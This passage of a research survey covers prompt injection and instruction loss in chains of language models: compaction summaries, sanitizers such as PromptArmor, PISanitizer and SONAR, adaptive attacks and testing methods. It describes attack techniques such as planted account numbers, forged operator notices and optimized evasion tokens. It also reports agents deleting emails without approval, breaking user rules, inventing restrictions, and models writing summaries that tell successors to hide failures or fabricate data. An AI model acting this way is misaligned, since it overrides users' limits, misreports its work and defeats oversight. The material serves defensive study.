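Their remedy gives the agent and the authorizer, Progent, different texts. When a user's message arrives, the harness attaches a message authentication code, a short tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. At compaction, the harness copies the tagged messages word for word and adds a tag for the complete list in order. The agent reads the summary, but Progent reads only the user's messages. If any message is missing, altered, repeated or out of place, the policy permits nothing. An attacker who tampers with the messages can therefore stop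 the agent's work but can't shape the policy.

In 40 attacked sessions, no attacker action succeeded under this gate while the agent read the summary, compared with seven without the gate. The agent finished 19 of the 40 user tasks when the harness presented the summary as a tool result, down from 27 before compaction. The gate didn't cause that drop, since the agent finished 18 with the summary in the same position and no gate.

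If the user asks the agent to make whatever change a notice requests, the account number has to come from the notice, and the bound applies again despite the gate. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed benchmark sessions, not in a working product.

In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex, whose reviewing component, Guardian, now attributes summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues planted a false user request in the summary, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 attacker actions and the new version approved none. A filter that Fei and colleagues based on the same idea failed when the history passed through a file the agent could edit, because an attacker could insert old or forged user messages there.

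### When the user's own limits vanish

A summarizer that kept every detail would also keep the attacker's account number, so more faithful summaries would make the last attack easier. But short summaries focus on the current task and tend to lose rules that the user set much earlier.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this with nine tasks. Each session begins with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Routine work then fills the history, and the last request is for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's final action, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model. With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for the two worst models and 0% for the best, GLM-5.1. When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions.

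Violations of rules specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, rose from 0% to 50%. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, presumably because models follow such norms without a reminder. A test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase.

Agents never broke the rule when a judge model found that it was still in the compacted context, but they broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. Chen also had three models continue from each other's summaries, with 15 sessions for each pair. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

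| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Both the summarizer and the agent affect whether the failure occurs, though Chen attributes it to the summarizer alone. The summarizer clearly matters more for GLM, which seemed safe until it received another model's summary. But the agent also matters, since Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

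Chen deliberately set tight limits on summary length. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows longer summaries should do better. But the ready-made summarizer in LangMem, a memory library for agents, led to violations in 95% of 20 runs with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM.

An attacker can also plant text that tells the summarizer to leave the rule out. If the summarizer follows the instruction, the summary may contain neither the rule nor the attack, so a detector reading it would find nothing. Chen's fixed version of this attack caused no more violations on average than ordinary compaction (28% against 30%), though it raised GLM's violation rate from 0% to 22%. On the organization-specific tasks, Claude broke the rule in 65% of sessions with the most effective of several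 wordings, compared with 40% when the attacker added a long document without such an instruction.

### Deleted emails and forgotten constraints

In February 2026, a Meta AI safety director described how her agent had deleted emails after she told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on the model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user asked the agent to continue.

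In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before summarizing its history. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the user's restriction. Restating the restriction in the next message lowered the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Chen's result that agents always follow a rule that survives summarization therefore doesn't hold in general.

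In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 kinds of constraint into long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions. The methods they tried kept only 17% of the constraints on average. Results varied widely, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. Constraints survived more often in short histories, near the end of the history, or when the user called them important, which raised survival from 24% to 38% with one summarizer.

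The researchers built many of these histories by joining separate conversations, about 128 for each chat history. Real sessions usually stay closer to one subject, which could make a constraint easier to keep. But they also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real coding requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those.

Both groups had more success when they stored the rules outside the summary. Chen's harness reinserts the rules' original wording after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in the main tests, using about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so the reminder didn't make them overcautious.

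Wang and colleagues use a small model to read each user message and add any constraints to a separate list, which the harness attaches to the summary. The list kept 90–95% of constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the downstream model chose the one that satisfied the constraint 93–96% of the time. With an ordinary summary, it did so about 54% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

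These lists still depend on knowing who wrote each piece of text. In Chen's tests, a forged operator notice cancelling the stored rule led to violations in 17% of sessions. Marking the rule as one that no document could override lowered this only to 10%. Reading constraints only from user messages should keep out most forged ones. But if the harness has inserted an earlier summary as a user message, an extractor could copy an attacker's false rule from that summary into the permanent list.

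### Instructions that nobody gave

Summaries can also gain new permissions and restrictions without an attacker. OpenAI described such cases in *Self-generated prompt injections in compaction summaries*, a report on models in training (updated September 16, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes these models as "deliberately subverting themselves". *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes a less dramatic case from the report, in which an agent followed task restrictions that its predecessor had invented. A summarizer could invent such a restriction by mistake.

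A second OpenAI report covers summaries containing instructions for the next agent to hide failures or make up missing data without admitting it. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI says better grading lowered the rate in later training. These figures come from unfinished models, so they don't show how often released products do this. But Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported in August 2026 that a summary had presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorization.

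Chu looked for the same problem in small open models. Each artificial office or coding task had a hidden record of which actions the agent could take and which needed approval. After compaction, a rule-based filter flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers compared them with that record. On new tasks, the readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% by gpt-oss-20b. Invented permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the readers didn't check summaries that the filter hadn't flagged. One author reread 60 of the cases and found more unsupported statements than the AI readers had.

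Chu tested whether false statements of permission changed the agent's behaviour by returning each task to the moment of compaction and replacing those statements with neutral filler. Agents took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs when the false permissions were left in, 7 when they were replaced, and 25 when other sentences were replaced instead. Agents given the full history instead of a summary took no unauthorized actions. In several cases, someone had granted an approval and later withdrawn it, but the summary left out the withdrawal.

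This is fairly good evidence that false permissions cause harm. However, Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 of 48 to 11. The evidence for invented restrictions is weaker. Replacing them had no clear effect in the planned test, where agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs before the change and 119 after.

Many invented restrictions seem to begin before the summary. In 46 of 64 early cases, the agent had already guessed in its reasoning that an ordinary action might need approval, and the guess became a requirement in the summary. The operator's prompt had encouraged such guesses by saying vaguely that some actions need approval. Chu replaced that sentence with one saying that approval is necessary only where the rules or the user's request call for it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction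 fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for genuinely required approvals about as often as before. The new wording suits tasks where every requirement is written down, but it could stop an agent from asking when it should if people rely on unwritten rules.

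## Rewriting on purpose to remove embedded instructions

A sanitizer is a model that removes embedded instructions from untrusted text and passes the cleaned text to a downstream model, which does the user's task. Ordinary summarizers and translators sometimes remove these instructions too, but by accident. Like any other upstream model, the sanitizer has to read the instructions first and may follow them.

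The simplest sanitizer is a language model that paraphrases the whole text, in the hope that rewording it will remove any embedded instructions. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, tested one on everyday requests with planted commands. The downstream model rarely carried out the command, but in 82.7% of cases the paraphrasing model had already done so. Anyone checking only the downstream model's answers would have counted these cases as successes for the defence.

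Other methods therefore restrict what the sanitizer can write, or avoid using a model that follows instructions.

### PromptArmor: a model finds the passage and code deletes it

PromptArmor, which Shi, Zhu and colleagues introduced in July 2025, still uses a language model, but only to decide whether the untrusted text contains an embedded instruction and to quote the suspect passage. Ordinary code then finds the closest match in the original text and deletes it, leaving the rest unchanged. In the supplier's email, the model would quote the hidden line about the bank account, and the code would delete it.

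An attacker who manipulates the model can make it miss the attack or pick out an innocent passage, but can't make it write a new account number into the email, which a manipulated paraphraser could do.

PromptArmor has performed disappointingly in other groups' tests. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, built their own version with GPT-4o and tested it on six sets of long-document tasks. An attack combining several standard tricks succeeded in 27–97% of runs without a defence, depending on the set, and in 24–75% with PromptArmor. The defence did not worsen results on clean documents.

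Datta and colleagues tested PromptArmor on BIPIA, a benchmark with instructions planted in emails, code and other texts, apparently using a small guard model with 8 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded in 19–79% of cases with PromptArmor and 27–83% without a defence, but attacks in emails succeeded slightly more often with PromptArmor than without it. A stronger guard model might do much better. Both groups were also comparing PromptArmor with a method of their own.

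Long documents are difficult because the instruction is such a small part of the text. Detectors had the same trouble in tests by Geng and colleagues. Meta's PromptGuard missed 50–99% of the long documents that contained an attack, while two other detectors flagged every document, including the clean ones. A sanitizer that runs only when a detector flags a document would therefore have missed at least half the attacks or cut text from every clean document, depending on the detector.

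### PISanitizer: a model obeys so that the program can see why

PISanitizer doesn't wait for an alarm. It orders a small model to do whatever the untrusted text tells it to, then looks for the words that influenced the model. This is safe because the model writes only one token, which the program doesn't pass on. The method has five steps:

1. The program gives the untrusted text to Llama-3.1-8B with an order to follow any instructions in it, and leaves out the user's request.
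2. The model generates a single token.
3. The program measures how much attention the model paid to each token of the text while generating it.
4. It smooths these scores along the text and groups peaks that are less than ten tokens apart, because an instruction is usually a run of words.
5. It deletes the group with the highest score if that score is above a threshold, then repeats the process up to five times in case there are more instructions.

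In the third step, the score for token *k* is

$$s_k = \max_{l}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh}$$

where *a* is the attention weight on that token from head *h* in layer *l*, and *H* is the number of heads in each layer. Taking the highest layer average, instead of averaging over all layers, keeps uninformative layers from diluting the signal.

When Geng and colleagues replaced the instruction to obey with the user's own request, the model also attended to words it needed for the answer. The program deleted some of these words, and the score on clean questions fell from 0.59 to 0.42.

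On the same long documents and attack as in the PromptArmor test, PISanitizer cut the attack success rate to at most 1%. It removed less than one token on average from clean documents and took about 1.8 seconds to clean a text. Most of these tests counted an attack as successful only if the reply began with the attacker's answer, which could miss attacks that took effect later. But success rates were also at most 1% on two other kinds of planted task, which a judge model scored.

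PISanitizer can't remove a false statement that gives no instruction. In one example from the paper, a page claims that a package called MalHttp is the best one for reading web pages, and a model repeats this to the user. The supplier's email could likewise state that the company's account now ends in 7730, which would give the small model no instruction to obey.

### SONAR: deleting sentences that don't fit the request

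SONAR, the method that Datta and colleagues propose, uses a natural language inference model instead of one that can follow instructions. The model takes two sentences and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It outputs only probabilities, so an attacker can mislead it but can't get it to carry out a task.

The input is the user's request and the untrusted text, which SONAR splits into sentences. For each sentence *S<sub>i</sub>* and the request *I*, it calculates

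$$a_i = p_e(I, S_i) - p_c(I, S_i), \qquad c_i = p_c(S_i, I), \qquad q_i = z(c_i) + z(-a_i)$$

Here *p<sub>e</sub>* is the probability that the first sentence supports the second, and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the first contradicts the second. The function *z* converts a score to the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for that text. A high *q<sub>i</sub>* means that a sentence conflicts with the request more than the other sentences in the text do. If most sentences in a manual have a contradiction score near 0.01 and a planted command has 0.20, a fixed cutoff of 0.50 would miss the command, even though its score is far above the manual's average.

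SONAR flags sentences whose *q<sub>i</sub>* is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, along with any that the inference model classifies as commands. It deletes these and any neighbouring sentences that also fit the request poorly or are closely linked to a flagged one, because attacks often include supporting text. Deleting only the flagged sentences raised the success rate of one kind of attack from 1.4% to 25.5%. The output is the remaining sentences in their original order.

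On BIPIA, SONAR lowered the attack success rate from 26.5–83% to 0–15%. Code was the hardest case, since it doesn't divide neatly into sentences.

The drawback is that SONAR flags at least one sentence in every text, even a clean one. If no sentence passes the threshold, it flags the one with the highest score. On clean inputs, the downstream models' task scores fell by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The average loss is modest, but in a short business email the removed sentence could be the one with the payment date.

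The researchers also report that changing the detection thresholds made no difference, and take this as a sign that embedded instructions stand out sharply. But many of the texts may have been too short for the thresholds to matter. In a text of three sentences or fewer, no score can be 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The clean texts in that test averaged 2.2 sentences, and those with the simplest attack averaged 3.2. In many of them, the check for commands or the rule that always flags something must have chosen the sentence. The BIPIA results are better evidence that the method works in general.

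Attackers could also exploit SONAR's deletions. As published, the algorithm removes everything between the first flagged sentence and the last, so someone who can add text at the top and bottom of a shared page might get the genuine content in between deleted.

### Isolated readers and AgentSys

Another approach leaves the attack in the text but keeps the text away from the model that can act. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Claude Code's web fetch tool similarly uses a separate model for the reading. But if the reading model can answer with any text, its answer can repeat the attacker's instruction.

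In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent must declare which fields it wants back, and their types, before it calls a tool. For example, it can request a name and an email address as strings. A temporary worker agent then reads the tool's output and fills in the fields. The worker receives the list of fields and a short record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the conversation. The main agent gets only the completed fields, so a long message with an embedded instruction can't enter its context whole.

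Unlike Willison's quarantined model, AgentSys workers can call tools, for example to look up a missing detail. If a call could change something outside the system, a separate model first compares it with the user's request. This model doesn't read the tool's output, so the attacker's text can't reach it directly. If the model blocks the call, a prompted sanitizer removes instructions from the output and the worker retries, up to a fixed number of times.

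On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers try to misuse an agent's tools, AgentSys lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to 0.8% with GPT-4o-mini. Isolation alone, without the checking model or sanitizer, lowered it to 2.2%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 64.4% of tasks, about the same as without a defence (63.5%). In the same tests, CaMeL, a stricter system that builds on the two-model idea, stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks.

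The restriction on answers is weaker than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests, because the main agent checks only that the answer is valid JSON, not that it has the declared fields and types. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that a string can still contain the attacker's text. If the main agent asks the worker for the supplier's account number, 7730 is a valid answer. AgentDojo measures whether an agent takes the attacker's action, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the facts reaching the agent are true.

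Limiting answers to a few fixed choices would leave less room for an attack, but the model reading the text can still choose the wrong one, as the model in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests often did.

### Why keyword rules did so well in one comparison

Keyword filters are much simpler than any of these methods, but they performed best in a June 2026 comparison. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) examines systems in which a model writes questions about a document and then answers them to produce training data for another model. An embedded instruction that distorts the answers could affect what the second model learns.

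Each document excerpt had an instruction inserted in the middle. The experiment used 17 types of instruction and six models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One of three filters then cleaned the excerpts. The first, a keyword filter, deleted sentences and paragraphs that contained typical override words or matched patterns for policy-like text. The second was a text classifier trained to recognize prompt injection, and the third was PromptArmor.

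| Filter | Answers that followed the embedded instruction | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | All |
| Keywords and patterns | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| Text classifier | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |

PromptArmor's poor result may partly reflect weak guard models. The paper doesn't name the guard, but the share of text that PromptArmor kept varied between the six models, while the share the classifier kept didn't. This suggests each model cleaned its own excerpts. If so, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters had to find the attacks in its excerpts.

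The keyword filter benefited from the choice of attacks. Six of the 17 types used the same instruction, to answer with one fixed phrase and nothing else, and differed mainly in layout. A few patterns can match almost all such attacks, and the filter often stopped these types entirely. It did worst on instructions spread over several lines, some of which matched no pattern. A real attacker would first reword a blocked instruction and try again, but the attacks in this test were fixed.

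The documents also helped, because they were medical records and research papers on language processing, which rarely contain phrases like those in the filter. But Khodayari and colleagues found that many web pages containing such phrases are tutorials or news about prompt injection, and a keyword filter would cut passages from those pages too.

Keyword rules are still worth having because they take little compute and many published attacks use familiar wording, but this result is weak evidence of how well they would work against new attacks.

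### Instructions that the task needs

Users often ask an agent to follow instructions in a document. For example, a clerk who says "pay this invoice" wants the agent to follow the invoice's payment instructions. However, sanitizers are usually designed on the assumption that untrusted text should contain only information.

Geng and colleagues tested PISanitizer on AgentDojo. It lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, but when there was no attack, the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 82% to 71%. They examined 13 cases in which the sanitizer had affected the result, and 11 contained a harmless instruction that the task needed. One was a request to pay a bill by bank transfer to a given account, and the text alone doesn't show whether such an account is genuine.

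AgentSys had a similar problem when Wen and colleagues sanitized every tool output instead of waiting until a tool call was blocked. Attacks almost never succeeded, but the agent completed only 51% of tasks.

*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to measure this conflict. The researchers took 89 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal and removed a necessary detail from each user's request. They then put the detail where the agent would come across it, such as in a file comment, next to an unrelated instruction. To do well, the agent had to use the detail and ignore the other instruction.

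All six defences tested, including PromptArmor, made agents less likely to follow the unrelated instruction, but agents also completed fewer tasks. The most extreme result came from the sanitizer SIC with GPT-5.4 mini. The agent followed the unrelated instruction in 3% of runs, down from 65%, but its task completion fell from 36% to 1% because SIC also removed details necessary for the tasks. Every task in the benchmark depends on such a detail, so the loss would be smaller in ordinary work, where many tasks don't.

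Task Shield, which checks whether an instruction serves the user's goal, did much better with the same agent. It lowered the rate of unrelated actions to 7% and kept task completion at 33%. It did not do as well with two other models, probably because it relies on the agent's own model to judge relevance.

Some models are good at this judgment without any defence. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the unrelated instructions and solved 77% of the tasks after reading the necessary detail (counting only tasks it could solve from the full request). GPT-5.5 solved 85% but ignored only 27% of the unrelated instructions. These instructions were harmless, such as saving a system setting to a file, so the result doesn't show how well Claude would resist a determined attacker.

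Geng and colleagues suggest using PISanitizer to find instructions without always deleting them. A person or a fixed policy could then decide whether to allow sensitive steps such as payments. Human approval would work well for occasional bank transfers, but an agent in a terminal may read instructions in nearly every file it opens, and few people would check them all carefully.

### Attackers who adapt to the sanitizer

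A defence that works against a fixed set of attacks can fail once an attacker knows about it and works around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes how stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection.

DataSentinel is a language model used as a detector. It gives a model a test instruction together with the untrusted text, and raises an alarm if the model doesn't follow the test instruction. Datta and colleagues found that it caught all of the ordinary attacks. They then used an optimization program to find 20 tokens to add to each attack, and 96.5% of the attacks got through. The program required access to the detector's weights, but the same risk applies to any sanitizer that relies on a language model's judgment.

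Datta and colleagues reply that SONAR is safer because its inference model can't follow instructions. They tried to defeat SONAR by optimizing attacks to look less contradictory, repeating the command, and mixing it with sentences that fit the request. None of these succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. But the optimized attack targeted only the contradiction score. SONAR also checks for commands and scores how well the request supports each sentence, so an attack optimized against all three would be a harder test.

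PISanitizer is meant to work because an attacker has to meet two conflicting goals. An instruction must strongly influence the downstream model, but the more strongly a model follows it, the more attention it should draw from the small model that does the cleaning. Geng and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks, including two that used optimization, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. The optimization had difficulty producing text that met both goals. These results are encouraging, but the method's own developers ran the tests, and a better search might succeed.

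Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, accepts that some attacks will get through and limits what they can do. Like the paraphraser, his pipeline rewrites the whole text. A model turns each untrusted source into plain statements of fact, keeping what is relevant to the task, and labels show the downstream model how far to trust each source. But ordinary code outside the model uses only trusted inputs to decide which task to perform and whether any action may go ahead.

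With Gemma 4 26B, the pipeline resisted 94% of embedded instructions, compared with 27% for the model alone, and the quality of its answers on clean tasks fell by about 4%. It resisted 87% of attacks from attackers who adapted to it, but there were only 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker, so the true rate could be about 70% to 95%. The successful attacks changed the answer, for example by turning a summary into a haiku, but none triggered an action. The pipeline therefore protects the payments agent better than the clerk, who could still read a false account number in the summary.

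### Reporting the deletion and keeping the original

A sanitizer that keeps no record of what it removes destroys the evidence of an attack, just as a summarizer does when it drops an instruction. A sanitizer differs from such a summarizer only if it reports what it removed and keeps the original text.

PromptArmor, PISanitizer and SONAR identify passages before deleting them, so a program could easily save each passage with its position in the original. It could also check that the remaining text all appears in the original in the same order, which would reveal any text the sanitizer had added. A paraphrase can't be checked this simply because its wording differs from the original.

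Systems that use isolated workers to read untrusted text need to log that text separately. AgentSys discards a worker's context once the main agent has the answer, so the page the worker read is lost unless the system saves it elsewhere. If the worker can't produce an answer, it returns a fixed error message, so the main agent can detect the failure.

The one advantage of removing instructions silently is that attackers learn less. Shkolnikov's pipeline replies normally after removing an attack, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the attack worked. An operator can keep this advantage and still report removals by sending the reports to a log or a detector instead of including them in the reply. A report also shouldn't quote the deleted passage to the downstream model, because the model would then receive the instruction anyway. A short notice that the sanitizer removed something is enough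 for the agent. A person can look up the original and restore any passage that the task needed.

Deleting the hidden line from the supplier's email is enough to get the invoice paid to the right account. But unless the clerk learns that the line was there, nobody will warn the supplier that someone has broken into its mailbox.

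## How to test a chain of models

A chain's final answer can look safe even when the upstream model has followed a planted command, as happened with the paraphraser that Datta and colleagues tested. A team therefore has to record each model's output and sort the results by outcome to learn how the chain handles an attack.

### Why one overall rate misleads

Suppose a team sends 1,000 attacked documents, such as variants of the supplier's email, through a summarizer that refuses none of them, then runs an injection detector on the summaries.

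| Outcome | Summaries | Flagged | Share flagged | Dangerous and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Dropped | 400 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Reworded | 200 | 80 | 40% | 120 |
| Neutralized | 200 | 100 | 50% | none |
| Carried through | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 29% | 210 |

The detector flags 29% of the summaries, but this figure is of little use. It counts 400 summaries with no instruction left to find as misses, and 100 flags on summaries that only report the attack as successes, although those flags prevent no harm. The detector catches 190 of the 400 dangerous summaries and misses 210.

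In general, the share of attacked documents that lead to a dangerous output the detector misses is

$$M = \sum_{o \in D} p_o\,(1 - d_o)$$

Here *D* is the set of dangerous outcomes (obeyed, reworded and carried through), *p<sub>o</sub>* is the probability of outcome *o*, and *d<sub>o</sub>* is the share of those outputs that the detector flags. In the example, *M* is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.21.

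Calculating the terms separately shows what to fix. Even a detector that perfectly recognized the attacker's own wording would prevent only 10 of the 210 misses, because the other 200 occur when the summarizer obeys or rewords the instruction.

The overall rate can even fall when the chain gets safer. Suppose the team switches to a better summarizer that drops 700 of the instructions, neutralizes 200, rewords 40, carries 40 through and obeys 20. With the same detector, the share of summaries flagged falls from 29% to about 16%, which looks like worse detection, but the number of dangerous summaries missed falls from 210 to 44.

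The end-to-end attack success rate also depends on the share of missed outputs that the downstream model acts on. If the payments agent acts on half of the 210 missed summaries, the rate is 10.5%. The rate would be the same if the chain missed only 105 dangerous summaries and the agent acted on all of them, but that chain would need quite different repairs.

Later stages hide earlier failures in real systems too. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, examined 1,500 runs of five systems that search documents and write answers from what they find. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still produced a correct answer. These faults were not attacks, but a test that checks only final answers would miss a successful attack on an early stage in the same way.

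Final outputs can also look safer than the messages behind them. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, gave groups of agents tasks involving private data. In 27.2% of runs, the final output contained private data that the task didn't need. When the researchers also checked shared memory and the agents' messages to each other, the figure rose to 68.9%. Checking only the output therefore misses about 60% of the runs with a leak. *AgentLeak* says it misses 41.7% of violations, but 41.7 is the difference between the two rates in percentage points.

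### Following a canary through two agents

Testers can log how far an attack text gets by adding a canary, a unique code they can search for. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang put a canary in every planted instruction and searched for it in every tool call. The study covers 950 runs with five models. The attacks arrived by six routes: web text, stored memory, tool responses, visible text in PDFs, invisible text in PDFs, and audio.

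The test most relevant to rewriting has two agents that run on the same model. Agent A fetches a web page and writes a summary of it to shared memory. Agent B reads the summary and emails a report. The web page contains an instruction to send a report to the attacker as well. Wang recorded whether the canary reached each of four stages:

- Exposed means that the canary appeared in something a tool returned to an agent.
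- Persisted means that Agent A wrote it to memory.
- Relayed means that Agent B read it from memory.
- Executed means that it appeared in an outgoing action, such as an email.

| Model | Runs | Exposed | Persisted | Relayed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
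| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the two Claude models, the canary disappeared in all 40 runs when Agent A wrote its summary. Agent B never received it, so these runs don't show whether Claude would have resisted it as the reader. Wang tested this in a small experiment with PDFs, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it. Haiku carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that Haiku can follow such an instruction as the reader, even though it dropped the canary every time it wrote the summary.

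Wang's overall rates hide even larger differences between kinds of attack. Four kinds of text attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 53% of the time overall. Three of them succeeded every time, and the fourth, which told the agent to give itself more permissions first, never did. DeepSeek's overall rate was 25%. It always obeyed an instruction in a tool response (8 of 8 runs) but never obeyed one that was already in memory when the run began (0 of 24), so a team that tested only stored memory would have judged it safe.

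Logging whether a model received the attacker's instruction also identifies runs that did not test its resistance. In the PDF tests, GPT-5-mini did not call the tool for reading PDFs in any of its 18 runs, so it never received the instruction, and its 0% attack success rate is not evidence of resistance.

### Defences on the wrong channel

Wang tried three simple defences, separately and together, on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. The attacks through tool responses and between agents still succeeded in every run, with eight runs for each combination. Wang attributes this to defences that cover a different channel from the one the attack uses:

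- A second model checked the agent's outgoing queries, but the instructions were in the incoming results.
- Delimiters marked documents as untrusted, but the instructions came in responses to function calls. The delimiters also lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion from 63% to 50%.
- A keyword filter scanned whatever an agent wrote to memory, so it could not catch instructions that were in memory from the start.

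Wang doesn't fully explain why the keyword filter's results differed between tests. In the two-agent web test, Agent A wrote the instruction to memory and the filter should have scanned it, but the attack still succeeded. In the PDF tests, no attack succeeded in 12 runs with the same filter. Perhaps the text that Agent A wrote in the web test contained none of the filter's keywords.

The study has other limits. Each combination of model and text attack had only 8 to 36 runs, and the PDF combinations had three. Every run involved summarizing a document and emailing the result, and the attack texts were explicit and undisguised. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Wang also couldn't determine whether Claude's behaviour as a writer came from its training, the prompts or the design of the tools.

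A model that quoted the canary while explaining its refusal would count as having executed the attack. Wang read 22 compromised runs and found no such case, but the four text attacks succeeded 49 times in total, so the check seems to have covered fewer than half of those successes.

### What 0 out of 40 establishes

Zero successes in 40 runs doesn't establish a true rate of zero. The usual error bar for a proportion is no help here, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out, because it shrinks to nothing when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. The Wilson interval is

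$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 0 of 40, *p̂* is zero and *z*²/*n* is 0.096. The terms before and after the ± sign are then both 0.048, so the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.096/1.096, or 8.8%. (Wang prints 8%.) For either Claude model alone, with 0 of 20, the upper limit is 16%.

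When there are no successes, the upper limit simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). A team therefore needs 73 runs without a success to bring the limit below 5%, and 381 to bring it below 1%.

The choice of interval formula matters much less when the observed rate is not near 0% or 100%. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the observed rate is 88%, the usual interval is 84.3–91.7%, and the Wilson interval is 83.8–91.2%.

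Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one attack may not be. In *GitInject* (2026), a set of tests on AI agents that review code changes, each attack either succeeded in all five of its runs or failed in all five, so the four extra runs added almost no information. Wang set the models' temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs more alike, so the interval for Claude should probably be wider than 0–8.8%. A simple precaution is to count each distinct attack text once, however often the team runs it. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for grouped results like these.

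### When the canary disappears but the command survives

A search for a canary finds only an exact string. For example, a planted instruction might tell the agent to copy all reports to an outside address and include a code, which serves as the canary. If the summarizer writes that "reports should also go to the external archive", the code is gone, but a downstream model may still follow the instruction. Wang's logger would place this run at the exposed stage, as it would if the summarizer had dropped the instruction. Wang describes the summaries that Claude wrote as clean. That may be right, but a canary search alone isn't enough to confirm it.

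*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for rewriting that keeps the meaning of a text but loses the words that a tracking system relies on. In one example, a confidential note about fixing a bug in "Project Titan" becomes a note about a "flagship project" and then one about login security, so a search for the project's name no longer finds it.

Rewording an attack often doesn't change whether it works. For *GitInject*, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, for each of two places in a code project. All 20 paraphrases in the project's instruction file succeeded and all 20 in the description of a code change failed, as the original attacks had in those places. However, Claude had to preserve the attacker's goal, so this doesn't show how often an ordinary summarizer would preserve it.

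Sometimes a summary keeps the canary but weakens the instruction. In Wang's PDF tests, GPT-4o-mini as the reader acted on the instruction in all three runs where DeepSeek had written the summary, but in none of the three where GPT-4o-mini had written it, even though those summaries still contained the canary. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it less explicitly, but with three runs each, this is only a guess.

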